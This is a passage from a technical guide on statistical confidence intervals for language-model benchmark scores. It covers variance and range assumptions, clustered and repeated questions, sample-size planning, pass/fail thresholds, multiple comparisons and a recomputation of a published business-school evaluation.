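A numerical limit on the variance does help. The replacements add about (m − μ)²/τ to the variance, so if the variance can be at most σ², m can be at most about σ√τ from μ. When τ = ln(1/δ)/n, a sample contains no replacements with probability about δ, but the replacements can shift the mean by about σ√(ln(1/δ)/n). Lugosi and Mendelson prove that any estimator must allow for an error at least roughly this large, and the replacement argument explains where the logarithm comes from. A variance limit breaks the theorem's third condition, because mixing two distributions with distant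 means creates a large variance, while a known range breaks the second.

One alternative to a variance limit is a limit on the kurtosis, the mean of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, which makes it possible to estimate the variance reliably. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Catoni suggests assuming a limit of no more than 6 with 1,000 scores, and raising it in proportion to the sample size. The simulated mixture described above has a kurtosis of 28, so by this rule it would need more than 4,600 scores.

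Hammouda and colleagues instead assume that scores of moderate size contribute at least a fraction α of the variance. The half-width of their interval is proportional to 1/√(αn), as if the sample contained only αn scores. They prove that the evaluator cannot learn α from the sample. In their simulations with rare, distant scores, Student's t intervals missed the true mean too often. Their intervals, with α set to 0.25, kept the intended coverage.

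### What an evaluator can do

**Justifying a variance limit.** The limit has to come from knowledge of how the scores arise. Past scores alone cannot establish it, because they may not include a rare huge score, which would affect the variance even more than the mean. Suppose the rules of a simulated business keep each day's profit within a range of $200. If daily profits are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the yearly total is at most 100 × √365, or $1,911, and five runs give a Chebyshev half-width of $3,821. But a model that goes wrong in March may lose money every day until December. Its daily profits are then correlated, and the true standard deviation could be several times higher than $1,911, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

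An evaluator can **cap the score**, for example by stopping any run that reaches two hours and recording its time as 120 minutes. The scores then have a range of 120 minutes, and 100 runs give a Hoeffding half-width of 16.3 minutes. For log loss, the evaluator can treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss to 6.9. As with clipping, the interval is for the mean of the capped scores, so the evaluator should also report how many runs reached the cap.

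One option is to transform the score. Replacing a time t in minutes with t/(t + 10) gives a score between 0 and 1 without a sharp cut-off. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of long runs but does not by itself give a finite range. Either transformation can change which model looks better. If one model always takes 10 minutes and another takes 1 minute half the time and 64 minutes otherwise, the first has the lower mean time, 10 minutes against 32.5. But if we average the logarithms and convert back to minutes, the second has the lower time, 8 minutes against 10.

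A report can give the median instead, because a confidence interval for the true median needs no limit on the range or the variance. Each independent score has at most a 50% chance of falling below the median and at most a 50% chance of falling above it. All five runs therefore fall on the same side with probability at most 2/2⁵, so the lowest and highest scores enclose the median at least 93.75% of the time. Six runs raise this to 96.9%. With 100 runs, the 40th and 61st lowest scores enclose it at least 96.4% of the time. The interval is not guaranteed to contain the mean, which matters for total cost or profit. A model that loses everything in 40% of its runs can have the same median balance as one that never does.

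## How many independent observations does an evaluation contain?

In every formula so far, n is the number of independent scores. Counting them is easy if an evaluator draws each question separately and asks it once. It is harder if the model answers each question several times, or if several questions share a passage, a template or a code repository. The right count then depends on which mean the evaluator wants to estimate.

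### Two means from the same scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. The evaluator may want to estimate the benchmark mean, which is the model's average probability of success on those 100 questions, or the population mean, μ. These are the "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" described earlier.

For the benchmark mean, the questions are fixed and only the model's answers are random. If the runs are independent, there are 1,000 independent scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies even though their success probabilities differ from question to question, and it gives a half-width of 0.043 at 95% confidence.

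When the evaluator estimates the population mean, the choice of questions is random too. Ten runs of one question are then not independent, because all ten tend to fail if the question is hard. The evaluator can average each question's ten runs into one score between 0 and 1. This leaves 100 independent scores and a half-width of 0.136.

Using n = 1,000 for the population mean can invalidate the guarantee. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question and μ is 0.5, an interval extending 0.043 on either side of the average misses μ about 37% of the time.

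The choice of target can also change the result of a comparison. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Let x be the model's probability of success on a randomly drawn question. If the evaluator draws n questions and runs each one K times, the variance of the average is:

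( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K ) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[x(1 − x)] is the run-to-run variance on a single question, averaged over questions. Running each question more times reduces only the run-to-run part, while adding questions reduces both.

Miller gives an example in which x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6, so averaging K runs multiplies the single-run variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. The table shows the standard deviation of the average for 100 such questions.

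| Runs per question | Population mean | Benchmark mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.004 |

Hoeffding's interval for the population mean does not narrow when each question is run repeatedly, because a question's average score still lies between 0 and 1. To benefit from the lower variance of these averages, the evaluator needs an interval that adapts to the variance, such as an empirical Bernstein or betting interval.

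If the model answers in a single token, the evaluator can score each question by the probability of the correct token, which gives the same precision as unlimited runs. Setting the sampling temperature to zero also removes the run-to-run noise, but Miller advises against it. In the example above, if each question has two possible answers, the model always gives the more likely one at zero temperature. Every x then becomes 0 or 1, and Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average is no more precise than with one run per question at the original temperature, and for other distributions of x the mean changes too.

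*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval for the population mean by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model whose results varied most. The temperature was 0.3, and higher temperatures would probably create more noise for repeated runs to remove.

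Repeated runs help more when the evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores, while the run-to-run noise remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the variance of the difference. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the runs, so unlimited runs would cut the total standard error by more than half.

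Wang also estimates how far apart two models' scores must be to differ significantly at the 5% level on the 164 questions of HumanEval. For models with about 50% accuracy, the threshold is 11 percentage points if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many runs reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Intervals for a fixed benchmark

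An evaluator who runs 99 problems five times might treat all 495 results as one sample of independent 0/1 scores and compute a single interval. Zhou and colleagues found that for the median model this pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for the population mean and 1.96 times too wide for the benchmark mean.

Both errors come from differences in difficulty between problems. The pooled formula divides the variance from these differences by 495, although there are only 99 problems, so the interval is too narrow for the population mean. The interval is too wide for the benchmark mean because the formula includes this variance, even though a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems and differences in difficulty would cause no random error.

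*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites this finding and gives an extreme case. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its average is exactly 0.5 in every evaluation, but the pooled formula still uses a variance of 0.25 per run. Hoeffding's interval for the benchmark mean is valid here but far wider than necessary.

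Ye constructs intervals that use only the run-to-run variance and have a finite-sample guarantee. For every possible distribution of success probabilities among the benchmark's problems, the method calculates how much the results would vary between repeats of the evaluation, then uses Bernstein's inequality to check whether the observed results are plausible. The interval covers the target's values under all the distributions that pass this check.

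The same calculation gives intervals for other quantities, such as the share of problems the model solves at least half the time. For the share it can ever solve, only the lower limit is informative, because a model that fails a problem 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it.

In Ye's simulations, the guaranteed intervals always covered the target, while a common bootstrap method covered it too rarely in 41 of 135 settings. But on real results with up to 128 runs per problem, the guaranteed intervals were wider than those from AMARI, an existing large-sample method. Extending them to the population of problems made them about twice as wide as AMARI's.

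### Questions that share a source

DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If the passages are independent, an evaluator can get a guaranteed interval by averaging the scores for each passage and using the 588 averages as independent scores. Hoeffding's half-width is then 0.056, whereas treating all the questions as independent would give 0.014.

Averaging the 588 passage averages weights every passage equally, however many questions it has. To weight every question equally, the evaluator can use the earlier formula for weighted averages, with each passage's share of the questions as its weight. This increases the half-width if some passages have many more questions than others.

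The guaranteed interval allows for the possibility that all the questions about a passage get the same score. An approximate interval can use the actual correlation. Suppose each source supplies m questions, each score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same source have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of one source's scores is the sum of m variances, σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, ρσ²:

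mσ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m scores on a passage were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of independent questions. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Adding more questions about the same 100 passages cannot raise the effective number above the number of passages divided by ρ, which is 100/0.5 = 200.

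The same formula applies to repeated runs, with each question as a source. In Miller's example, the scores from two runs of the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so 100 questions are worth at most 300 independent scores, however many times each is run. For the LeetCode problems, the median correlation was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 3.98 with five runs. Its square root, 1.99, is close to the factor of 2.05 by which the pooled interval was too narrow.

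Using an effective number of questions as n in Hoeffding's formula does not give a guaranteed interval, because the design effect describes only the variance, and a variance proxy can be much larger than the variance. The evaluator should instead use the normal approximation and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect.

Miller's clustered standard error estimates this increase from the scores. For every pair of questions that share a source, it adds the product of their scores' deviations from the average. The table gives results for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with standard errors in percentage points. The last column is the number of questions divided by the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

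| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H, like DROP, tests reading comprehension, but it has only about three questions per passage. MGSM repeats the same mathematics problems in different languages.

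### When there are only a few sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how much clustering matters on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each mathematics template into many variants with different details. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems, but the number of templates ranged from 10 to 100. One small mathematics model answered every problem 16 times. The table shows how much the average score varied and how often nominal 95% intervals covered the score on the full set of problems.

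| Templates × variants | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, so the evaluator could not have seen the problem from the interval. Resampling whole templates worked much better, but ten templates were too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

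Qiu therefore estimated the correlation from a separate set of questions. It was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the interval should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, times as wide. This raised the coverage for ten templates to 93%, with an interval extending about 19 points either side of the average. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees coverage, but with only ten template averages its interval extends 43 points either side.

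A small correlation between questions from the same source can matter if each source supplies many questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems and found a median correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same repository. The standard deviation of the average score on 40 tasks was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories, which made the score from those two repositories about as precise as one from 26 random tasks.

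When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the ordinary interval contained the score on all 500 tasks 83% of the time. An interval from bootstrapping whole repositories never contained it, because every resample of a single repository is the same. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from ten earlier systems raised coverage to between 94% and 95% in the concentrated designs. These corrections apply to the average success rate. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the same correction reached only 76% coverage on GSM-Symbolic with ten templates.

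For AI agents, the shared source can be the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of model-scaffold combinations, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

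The nine benchmarks from one of the leaderboards each used only two or three scaffolds. Some models suit a particular scaffold better than others do, and adding tasks does not average out this advantage. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

### Sampling from a finite benchmark

An evaluator who grades only part of a benchmark usually draws questions without repeats, which makes the scores slightly dependent. Hoeffding's bound still holds because the mean of any continuous convex function of the sum, including the exponential in Chernoff's method, is no larger without repeats than when repeats are allowed.

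The dependence makes the average more accurate. Suppose a benchmark has N questions with fixed scores, an evaluator draws n of them, and the score on draw k is higher than expected. Because the benchmark's total is fixed, the remaining N − k questions must have a lower average than was expected before that draw. The evaluator's remaining n − k draws come from these questions, so on average they offset a fraction (n − k)/(N − k) of the excess and leave (N − n)/(N − k) of it.

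Applying Hoeffding's lemma to each draw, reduced by this factor, leads to the bound published by Serfling (1974). It multiplies Hoeffding's half-width by:

√( 1 − (n − 1)/N )

When n = N, the average is exact, but this factor is still slightly above zero. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, fixed this by working backwards from the full benchmark. For samples of more than half of the questions, they obtained a smaller factor:

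√( (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n) )

The table shows the half-widths at 95% confidence for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

| Questions graded | Hoeffding | Bardenet and Maillard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.129 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| 900 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 990 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0 |

The correction hardly matters when the evaluator grades a small share of the benchmark. In the earlier example with 738 questions from a benchmark of 10,000, it reduces the half-width only from 0.050 to 0.048. Bardenet and Maillard also derived versions of Bernstein's inequality for sampling without replacement, with a known or an estimated variance. The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for fixed benchmarks, described earlier, gives even tighter intervals.

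The half-width reaches zero because each question's score is fixed, so grading every question leaves nothing to estimate. If the model's answers vary between runs, grading all 1,000 questions once gives the exact average score of those 1,000 answers, but only an estimate of the model's average probability of success on the benchmark. Hoeffding's half-width for that estimate is still 0.043. The finite-benchmark correction also doesn't apply to the mean over a wider population of questions.

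The sources can also come from a small pool. In Qiu's design with eight repositories and five tasks from each, the standard deviation was slightly lower than for 40 tasks chosen at random. Only ten repositories had five or more tasks, so using eight of them represented the repositories more evenly than random selection did. Without the corrections for small pools, the predicted increases in standard deviation were wrong by 13% to 35%.

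### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

If new questions cost nothing and the evaluator wants the population mean, asking each question once is best. In Miller's example, the standard deviation is 0.016 for 1,000 questions asked once and 0.032 for 100 questions asked ten times.

Writing and checking new questions can be expensive, though. If a new question costs c and each run costs r, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per question is:

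√( (run-to-run variance / variance in difficulty) × (c / r) )

The ratio of the two variances was about 0.28 for their programming problems, so five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs as much as 88 runs. In Miller's example, the ratio is 2, so five runs per question are best when a new question costs as much as 12.5 runs.

Repeats also show how much the model's results vary, which an evaluator cannot learn from one run per question. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to shorten intervals for a fixed benchmark. The method estimates the average result of a planned set of runs, such as five runs of each of 880 tasks, when the evaluator's budget covers only some of the 4,400 runs.

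With a budget of 1,100 runs, the method works as follows:

1. Choose one of the five planned runs at random for each of the 880 tasks.
2. Choose 220 tasks at random and add a second run for each.
3. Average the results within each task, then across tasks.
4. Count how many of the 220 pairs disagree, with one success and one failure, and use this count to set the width of the interval.

If all five runs of every task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator cannot know that the runs would agree without repeats. For a task with L planned runs, the variance of one randomly chosen run is (L − 1)/(2L) times the probability that two different runs disagree. An upper limit on the rate of disagreement therefore gives an upper limit on the variance, which the evaluator can use in a bound like Bernstein's.

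The simpler of the two main intervals, called "Audit", has a half-width at 95% confidence of 0.010 if none of the 220 pairs disagree and 0.026 if 20 do. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs completely at random gives a half-width of about 0.026 if half of the runs succeed. In that case, Audit helps only if disagreements are fairly rare.

Cheng and colleagues proved that if runs of the same task always agree, repeating a fixed share of the tasks makes the width shrink like 1/M, where M is the number of tasks. With one run per task, it can shrink only like 1/√M.

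They tested a tighter interval, called "Joint", on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. For each of 16 model configurations, they repeatedly sampled 1,100 of the 4,400 results and compared Joint with completely random sampling at the same confidence level. Joint intervals were narrower on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. With 15 repeats instead of 220, the median reduction was 3.4%, and Joint was narrower in nine configurations.

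The method did much worse when one run could consist of several attempts. For agent runs of up to two attempts, Joint gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. For runs of up to 1,000 model responses, its intervals were narrower in 27 of 528 conditions, and their median width was about 50% greater. Skipping some LiveCodeBench tasks to allow more repeats also gave wider intervals than random sampling in all 16 configurations.

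The 30.6% reduction applies to intervals for the average of the 4,400 planned results. To cover the model's average probability of success on the 880 tasks, Cheng and colleagues extend both ends of the interval by Hoeffding's half-width for 4,400 runs. With an extra error probability of 1% for this step, the extension is 0.025 on each side, more than twice Audit's half-width when no pairs disagree.

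## How many scores does an evaluation need for a given interval width?

An evaluator can work this out before collecting any scores:

1. Decide which mean to estimate: the average over a fixed benchmark or over a wider population of questions.
2. Identify the independent unit, such as a question, a passage or a code repository.
3. Write down the lowest and highest possible scores, using the scoring rules.
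4. Choose the half-width ε and the error probability δ.
5. Choose a bound whose assumptions hold for these scores.
6. Solve its half-width formula for n, the number of independent units.
7. Collect the scores and report the interval together with the bound and its assumptions.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when tasks share a source. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory work, has 149 tasks, but several can come from the same published protocol, so it resamples whole protocols to compute its confidence intervals.

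The evaluator should choose the bound before seeing the scores. Someone who computes 95% intervals from five bounds and reports the shortest has no guarantee of 95% coverage, because the shortest may be the one that misses the true mean.

### One evaluation, seven methods

Suppose an evaluator draws 400 questions separately at random, and a grader gives each answer a rubric score between 0 and 1. The scores average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the half-width at 95% confidence and the number of scores that would reduce it to 0.03.

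| Method | Half-width, 400 scores | Scores for 0.03 | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.020 | 171 | That the sample is large enough |
| Gaffke | 0.021 | about 210 | The ends of the scale |
| Betting, constant bet | 0.027 | 325 | The ends of the scale |
| Bernstein | 0.030 | 406 | The ends of the scale and a variance limit |
| Chebyshev | 0.045 | 889 | A variance limit |
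| Maurer and Pontil | 0.055 | 950 | The ends of the scale |
| Hoeffding | 0.068 | 2,050 | The ends of the scale |

Every method also assumes independent scores. For Bernstein and Chebyshev, the evaluator must know in advance that the true standard deviation is at most 0.2.

Solving for n gives (1.96σ/ε)² for the normal approximation, σ²/(δε²) for Chebyshev, and R² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for Hoeffding. Bernstein's half-width contains both 1/√n and 1/n, so the evaluator solves a quadratic equation in 1/√n. The simpler sample-size formula given earlier gives 410 scores instead of 406. For Maurer and Pontil, trying different values of n is quickest.

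The two-sided version of Maurer and Pontil's bound contains ln(4/δ), and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the same term. Using ln(2/δ) by mistake would reduce the half-width from 0.055 to 0.049 but guarantee only 90% coverage.

The betting and Gaffke intervals depend on the individual scores, so the table assumes that half of them are 0.5 and half are 0.9. For the betting interval, the evaluator guesses a standard deviation of 0.2 beforehand, which gives a constant bet of 0.68 by the earlier formula. A candidate mean m below the average stays in the interval as long as:

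(1 + 0.68(0.9 − m))²⁰⁰ (1 + 0.68(0.5 − m))²⁰⁰ < 40

The limit is 2/δ = 40 because the evaluator splits the initial wealth between the two directions. The interval runs from 0.673 to 0.727. A bad guess only makes the interval wider. The half-width would be 0.033 with a guess of 0.1 and 0.034 with a guess of 0.4.

For bets that adapt to the scores, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas provide code in a public Python package called confseq.

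Hoeffding's inequality requires twelve times as many scores as the normal approximation, but it makes planning easier because its half-width doesn't depend on the scores' values. With 2,050 scores, the half-width is at most 0.03. The betting interval can be that narrow with 325 scores, but only if the standard deviation is no larger than about 0.2.

For rubric scores like these, Gaffke's interval or a betting interval is usually the best choice for guaranteed coverage. The normal approximation is reasonable if approximate coverage is acceptable, the sample is large and the average is not close to either end of the scale. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it for fewer than a few hundred questions. Bernstein's inequality is useful when a limit on the variance is known from outside the sample, and Chebyshev's is useful when the scores have no known range.

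### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and the evaluator subtracts one model's rubric score from the other's. The differences lie between −1 and 1, so R is 2. Hoeffding's inequality requires 8,198 questions for a half-width of 0.03, four times as many as for one model.

Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores, requires more questions per model when both models answer the same ones. If each model answered its own separately drawn questions, 4,099 per model would be enough. With shared questions, the bound must cover the case where one model does well exactly where the other does badly, although in practice models usually do badly on the same questions.

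If each model's scores have standard deviation σ and the two models' scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the differences is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The table shows the number of questions needed for a half-width of 0.03 when σ is 0.2.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of differences | Hoeffding | Maurer and Pontil | Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 8,198 | 1,898 | 812 | 342 |
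| 0.5 | 0.20 | 8,198 | 1,428 | 478 | 171 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 8,198 | 1,096 | 271 | 69 |

Pairing helps the methods that use the variance, but not Hoeffding's. Maurer and Pontil's bound benefits less than Bernstein's because much of its width comes from the term that depends only on the range.

Wang's measurements also show that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference is about the same as the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. A reader can use this as a rule of thumb to judge published results without seeing the individual answers. For two systems that each solve about 70% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2 percentage points. The systems must therefore be about 4 points apart to differ significantly at the 5% level.

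A half-width of 0.03 is not enough to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably. If the true difference is exactly 0.03, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. Miller gives a formula that also sets the chance of detecting a difference. For an 80% chance at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (true difference)²

With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a true difference of 0.03, this gives 349 questions instead of 171. A betting interval would require about 560. Miller's example has a variance of 1/9 and requires 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

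Evaluation software does not always test the mean difference. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a framework that recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for continuous scores that are not Gaussian. This test ranks the differences by size, which limits the influence of very large ones. It can therefore favor a model that is slightly better on most questions but much worse on a few, even if that model has the lower average.

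### Planning from a pilot

Most of these formulas require an estimate of the standard deviation, which often comes from a small pilot. If 30 pilot scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the evaluation needs 171 scores to reach a half-width of 0.03 under the normal approximation.

Thirty scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the scores are Gaussian, a 95% interval for σ runs from 0.16 to 0.27, so the number of scores required could be from 109 to 309. A cautious evaluator can plan with an upper limit on σ instead of the pilot's estimate. The 80% upper limit is 0.227, which raises the planned number to 221.

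For Gaussian scores, Charles Stein solved this problem exactly in 1945. The evaluator calculates the total number of scores from the pilot's standard deviation, but replaces 1.96 with the Student's t multiplier for the pilot's sample size, which is 2.045 for 30 scores. Here the total is 186, including the pilot. The average of all 186 scores, plus or minus 0.03, covers the true mean at least 95% of the time, however inaccurate the pilot's standard deviation was.

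Rare failures are a greater danger because a pilot can miss them. Suppose 98% of answers have scores around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 2% score zero. The true standard deviation is 0.15. But a pilot of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no zeros, in which case its standard deviation will be about 0.1. The evaluator will then plan for 43 scores, although the normal approximation requires 96 with the true standard deviation.

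A pilot this small also cannot provide a useful variance limit for Bernstein's inequality. With a standard deviation of 0.2, Maurer and Pontil's 95% upper limit for σ is 0.65 for 30 scores, which is above the largest possible value of 0.5. For 400 scores, the limit is 0.32.

It is safest to use the pilot only to choose n, then compute the interval from new scores with a method that does not need a known variance. If the pilot's variance estimate was too low, the interval will be wider than planned but still valid. An evaluator who may want to add more scores later should use a confidence sequence.

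### Pass or fail decisions

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model's true mean is above a threshold. A one-sided limit is enough for this, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) in most of the formulas. Suppose the pass mark is 0.65 in the example with 400 scores and an average of 0.70.

| Method | Margin below the average | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.016 | 0.684 |
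| Betting, constant bet | 0.024 | 0.676 |
| Bernstein | 0.027 | 0.673 |
| Chebyshev, one-sided version | 0.044 | 0.656 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.049 | 0.651 |
| Hoeffding | 0.061 | 0.639 |

The model passes under every method except Hoeffding's. With Maurer and Pontil's bound, it passes only because the limit is one-sided. The lower end of the two-sided interval is 0.645.

The evaluator can also use a one-sided upper limit to fail a model, and call the result undecided if the threshold lies between the two limits. The chance of a wrong decision is still at most δ, not 2δ, because only one error is possible for any given model, either passing it when its true mean is below the threshold or failing it when its true mean is above.

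The number of scores depends mainly on how close the true mean is to the threshold. If the mean is 0.05 above the threshold and the standard deviation is 0.2, an 80% chance of passing requires 99 scores with the normal approximation and 776 with Hoeffding's inequality. If the mean is only 0.01 above, both numbers are 25 times as large.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service. Three language-model judges rated each result from 0 to 10, where 8 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 8.04, with a 95% interval from 7.80 to 8.23. Because the interval includes 8, it leaves open whether the model's true average meets that standard.

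This interval implies a standard error of about 0.11, so the one-sided lower limit is about 7.86 and the model does not clearly pass. If its true mean were 8.04, it would have an even chance of passing with about 3,600 tasks and an 80% chance with about 8,300.

With enough tasks, the evaluator would know the average of these three judges' ratings precisely, but not whether scientists would accept the work, because the judges disagree about how strict to be. Two of them gave the model averages of 8.20 and 8.01, while the third gave it 7.90.

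### Several models or metrics

Dividing δ by 20, so that 20 intervals hold at once, widens Hoeffding's intervals by 35%, as in the earlier example with 20 conditions. The effect varies for other methods. The table continues the example with 400 scores.

| Method | One interval | Each of 20 intervals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.020 | 0.030 | 54% |
| Betting, constant bet | 0.027 | 0.036 | 34% |
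| Bernstein | 0.030 | 0.042 | 39% |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.055 | 0.082 | 48% |
| Hoeffding | 0.068 | 0.091 | 35% |
| Chebyshev | 0.045 | 0.200 | 347% |

Chebyshev's interval goes from narrower than Hoeffding's to more than twice as wide. The normal approximation's interval is still the narrowest, but the approximation is less reliable this far into the tails.

These corrections do not require the 20 averages to be independent, so they also work for 20 metrics computed from the same answers. The evaluator can divide δ unequally. Giving 4% to one main metric and splitting 1% evenly among the other 19 makes the main Hoeffding interval only 3% wider than if that metric had the full 5%. The other 19 half-widths rise from 0.091 under an equal split to 0.102.

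Nine models form 36 pairs, so an evaluator who picks out the top two after seeing the results should correct for all 36 comparisons. Brueckner and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.42 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to −0.20. Under the normal approximation, this correction widens the interval to about −0.78 to −0.06, which still excludes zero.

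Even so, Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the three judges. The other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated it far lower than they did. A correction for multiple comparisons accounts for chance differences between tasks, but not for a judge that may favour its own answers.

### A published evaluation, recomputed

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. A language-model judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the score was the share of criteria met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4%, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 87.1% to 89.7%. When the same answers earned credit only for meeting every criterion, the average was 49.6%, with an interval from 45.9% to 53.8%.

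The half-width of the first interval is 1.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.164 for the partial-credit scores. This is enough to recompute the interval under several bounds. The third column treats the 238 cases as the independent units, as explained below.

| Method | Partial credit, 615 questions | Partial credit, 238 cases | All or nothing, 615 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
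| Published bootstrap | 87.1% to 89.7% | – | 45.9% to 53.8% |
| KL bound | 84.6% to 91.6% | 82.0% to 93.2% | 44.1% to 55.1% |
| Maurer and Pontil | 84.8% to 92.0% | 81.8% to 95.0% | 42.0% to 57.2% |
| Hoeffding | 82.9% to 93.9% | 79.6% to 97.2% | 44.1% to 55.1% |

Hoeffding's half-width is 5.5 points for both kinds of scoring. Maurer and Pontil's is 3.6 points for partial credit but 7.6 points for all-or-nothing scores, which vary about three times as much. An exact betting or Gaffke interval requires the individual scores. Estimated from the standard deviation alone, the half-widths for partial credit would be about 1.8 points for a betting interval and 1.4 points for Gaffke's if the 615 questions were independent.

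But questions about the same case are not independent. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between the difficulties of questions from the same case. They allowed for this correlation in their regressions but not in their bootstrap, which resampled individual questions. With about 2.6 questions per case, the design effect is about 1.35, so the published interval should be about 16% wider, running from 86.9% to 89.9%.

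The guaranteed intervals widen more because they must hold for any correlation within a case. The third column uses one average per case and weights every case equally, assuming the overall average stays at 88.4%. Hoeffding's half-width rises to 8.8 points.

Counting units that are too small has the opposite effect. Treating each of the rubrics' 8,369 criteria as an independent 0/1 score would give a Hoeffding half-width of 1.5 points, close to the published figure. But criteria for the same answer are related, so this interval would have no guaranteed coverage.

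GPT-5.4 averaged 87.2% on the same questions, 1.2 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two models' intervals overlap. The overlap does not settle whether the models differ, because the separate intervals do not account for both models answering the same questions. If the questions were independent, a correlation above about 0.62 between the two models' scores would make the difference significant at the 5% level. Patel and colleagues could check the correlation from the individual scores.

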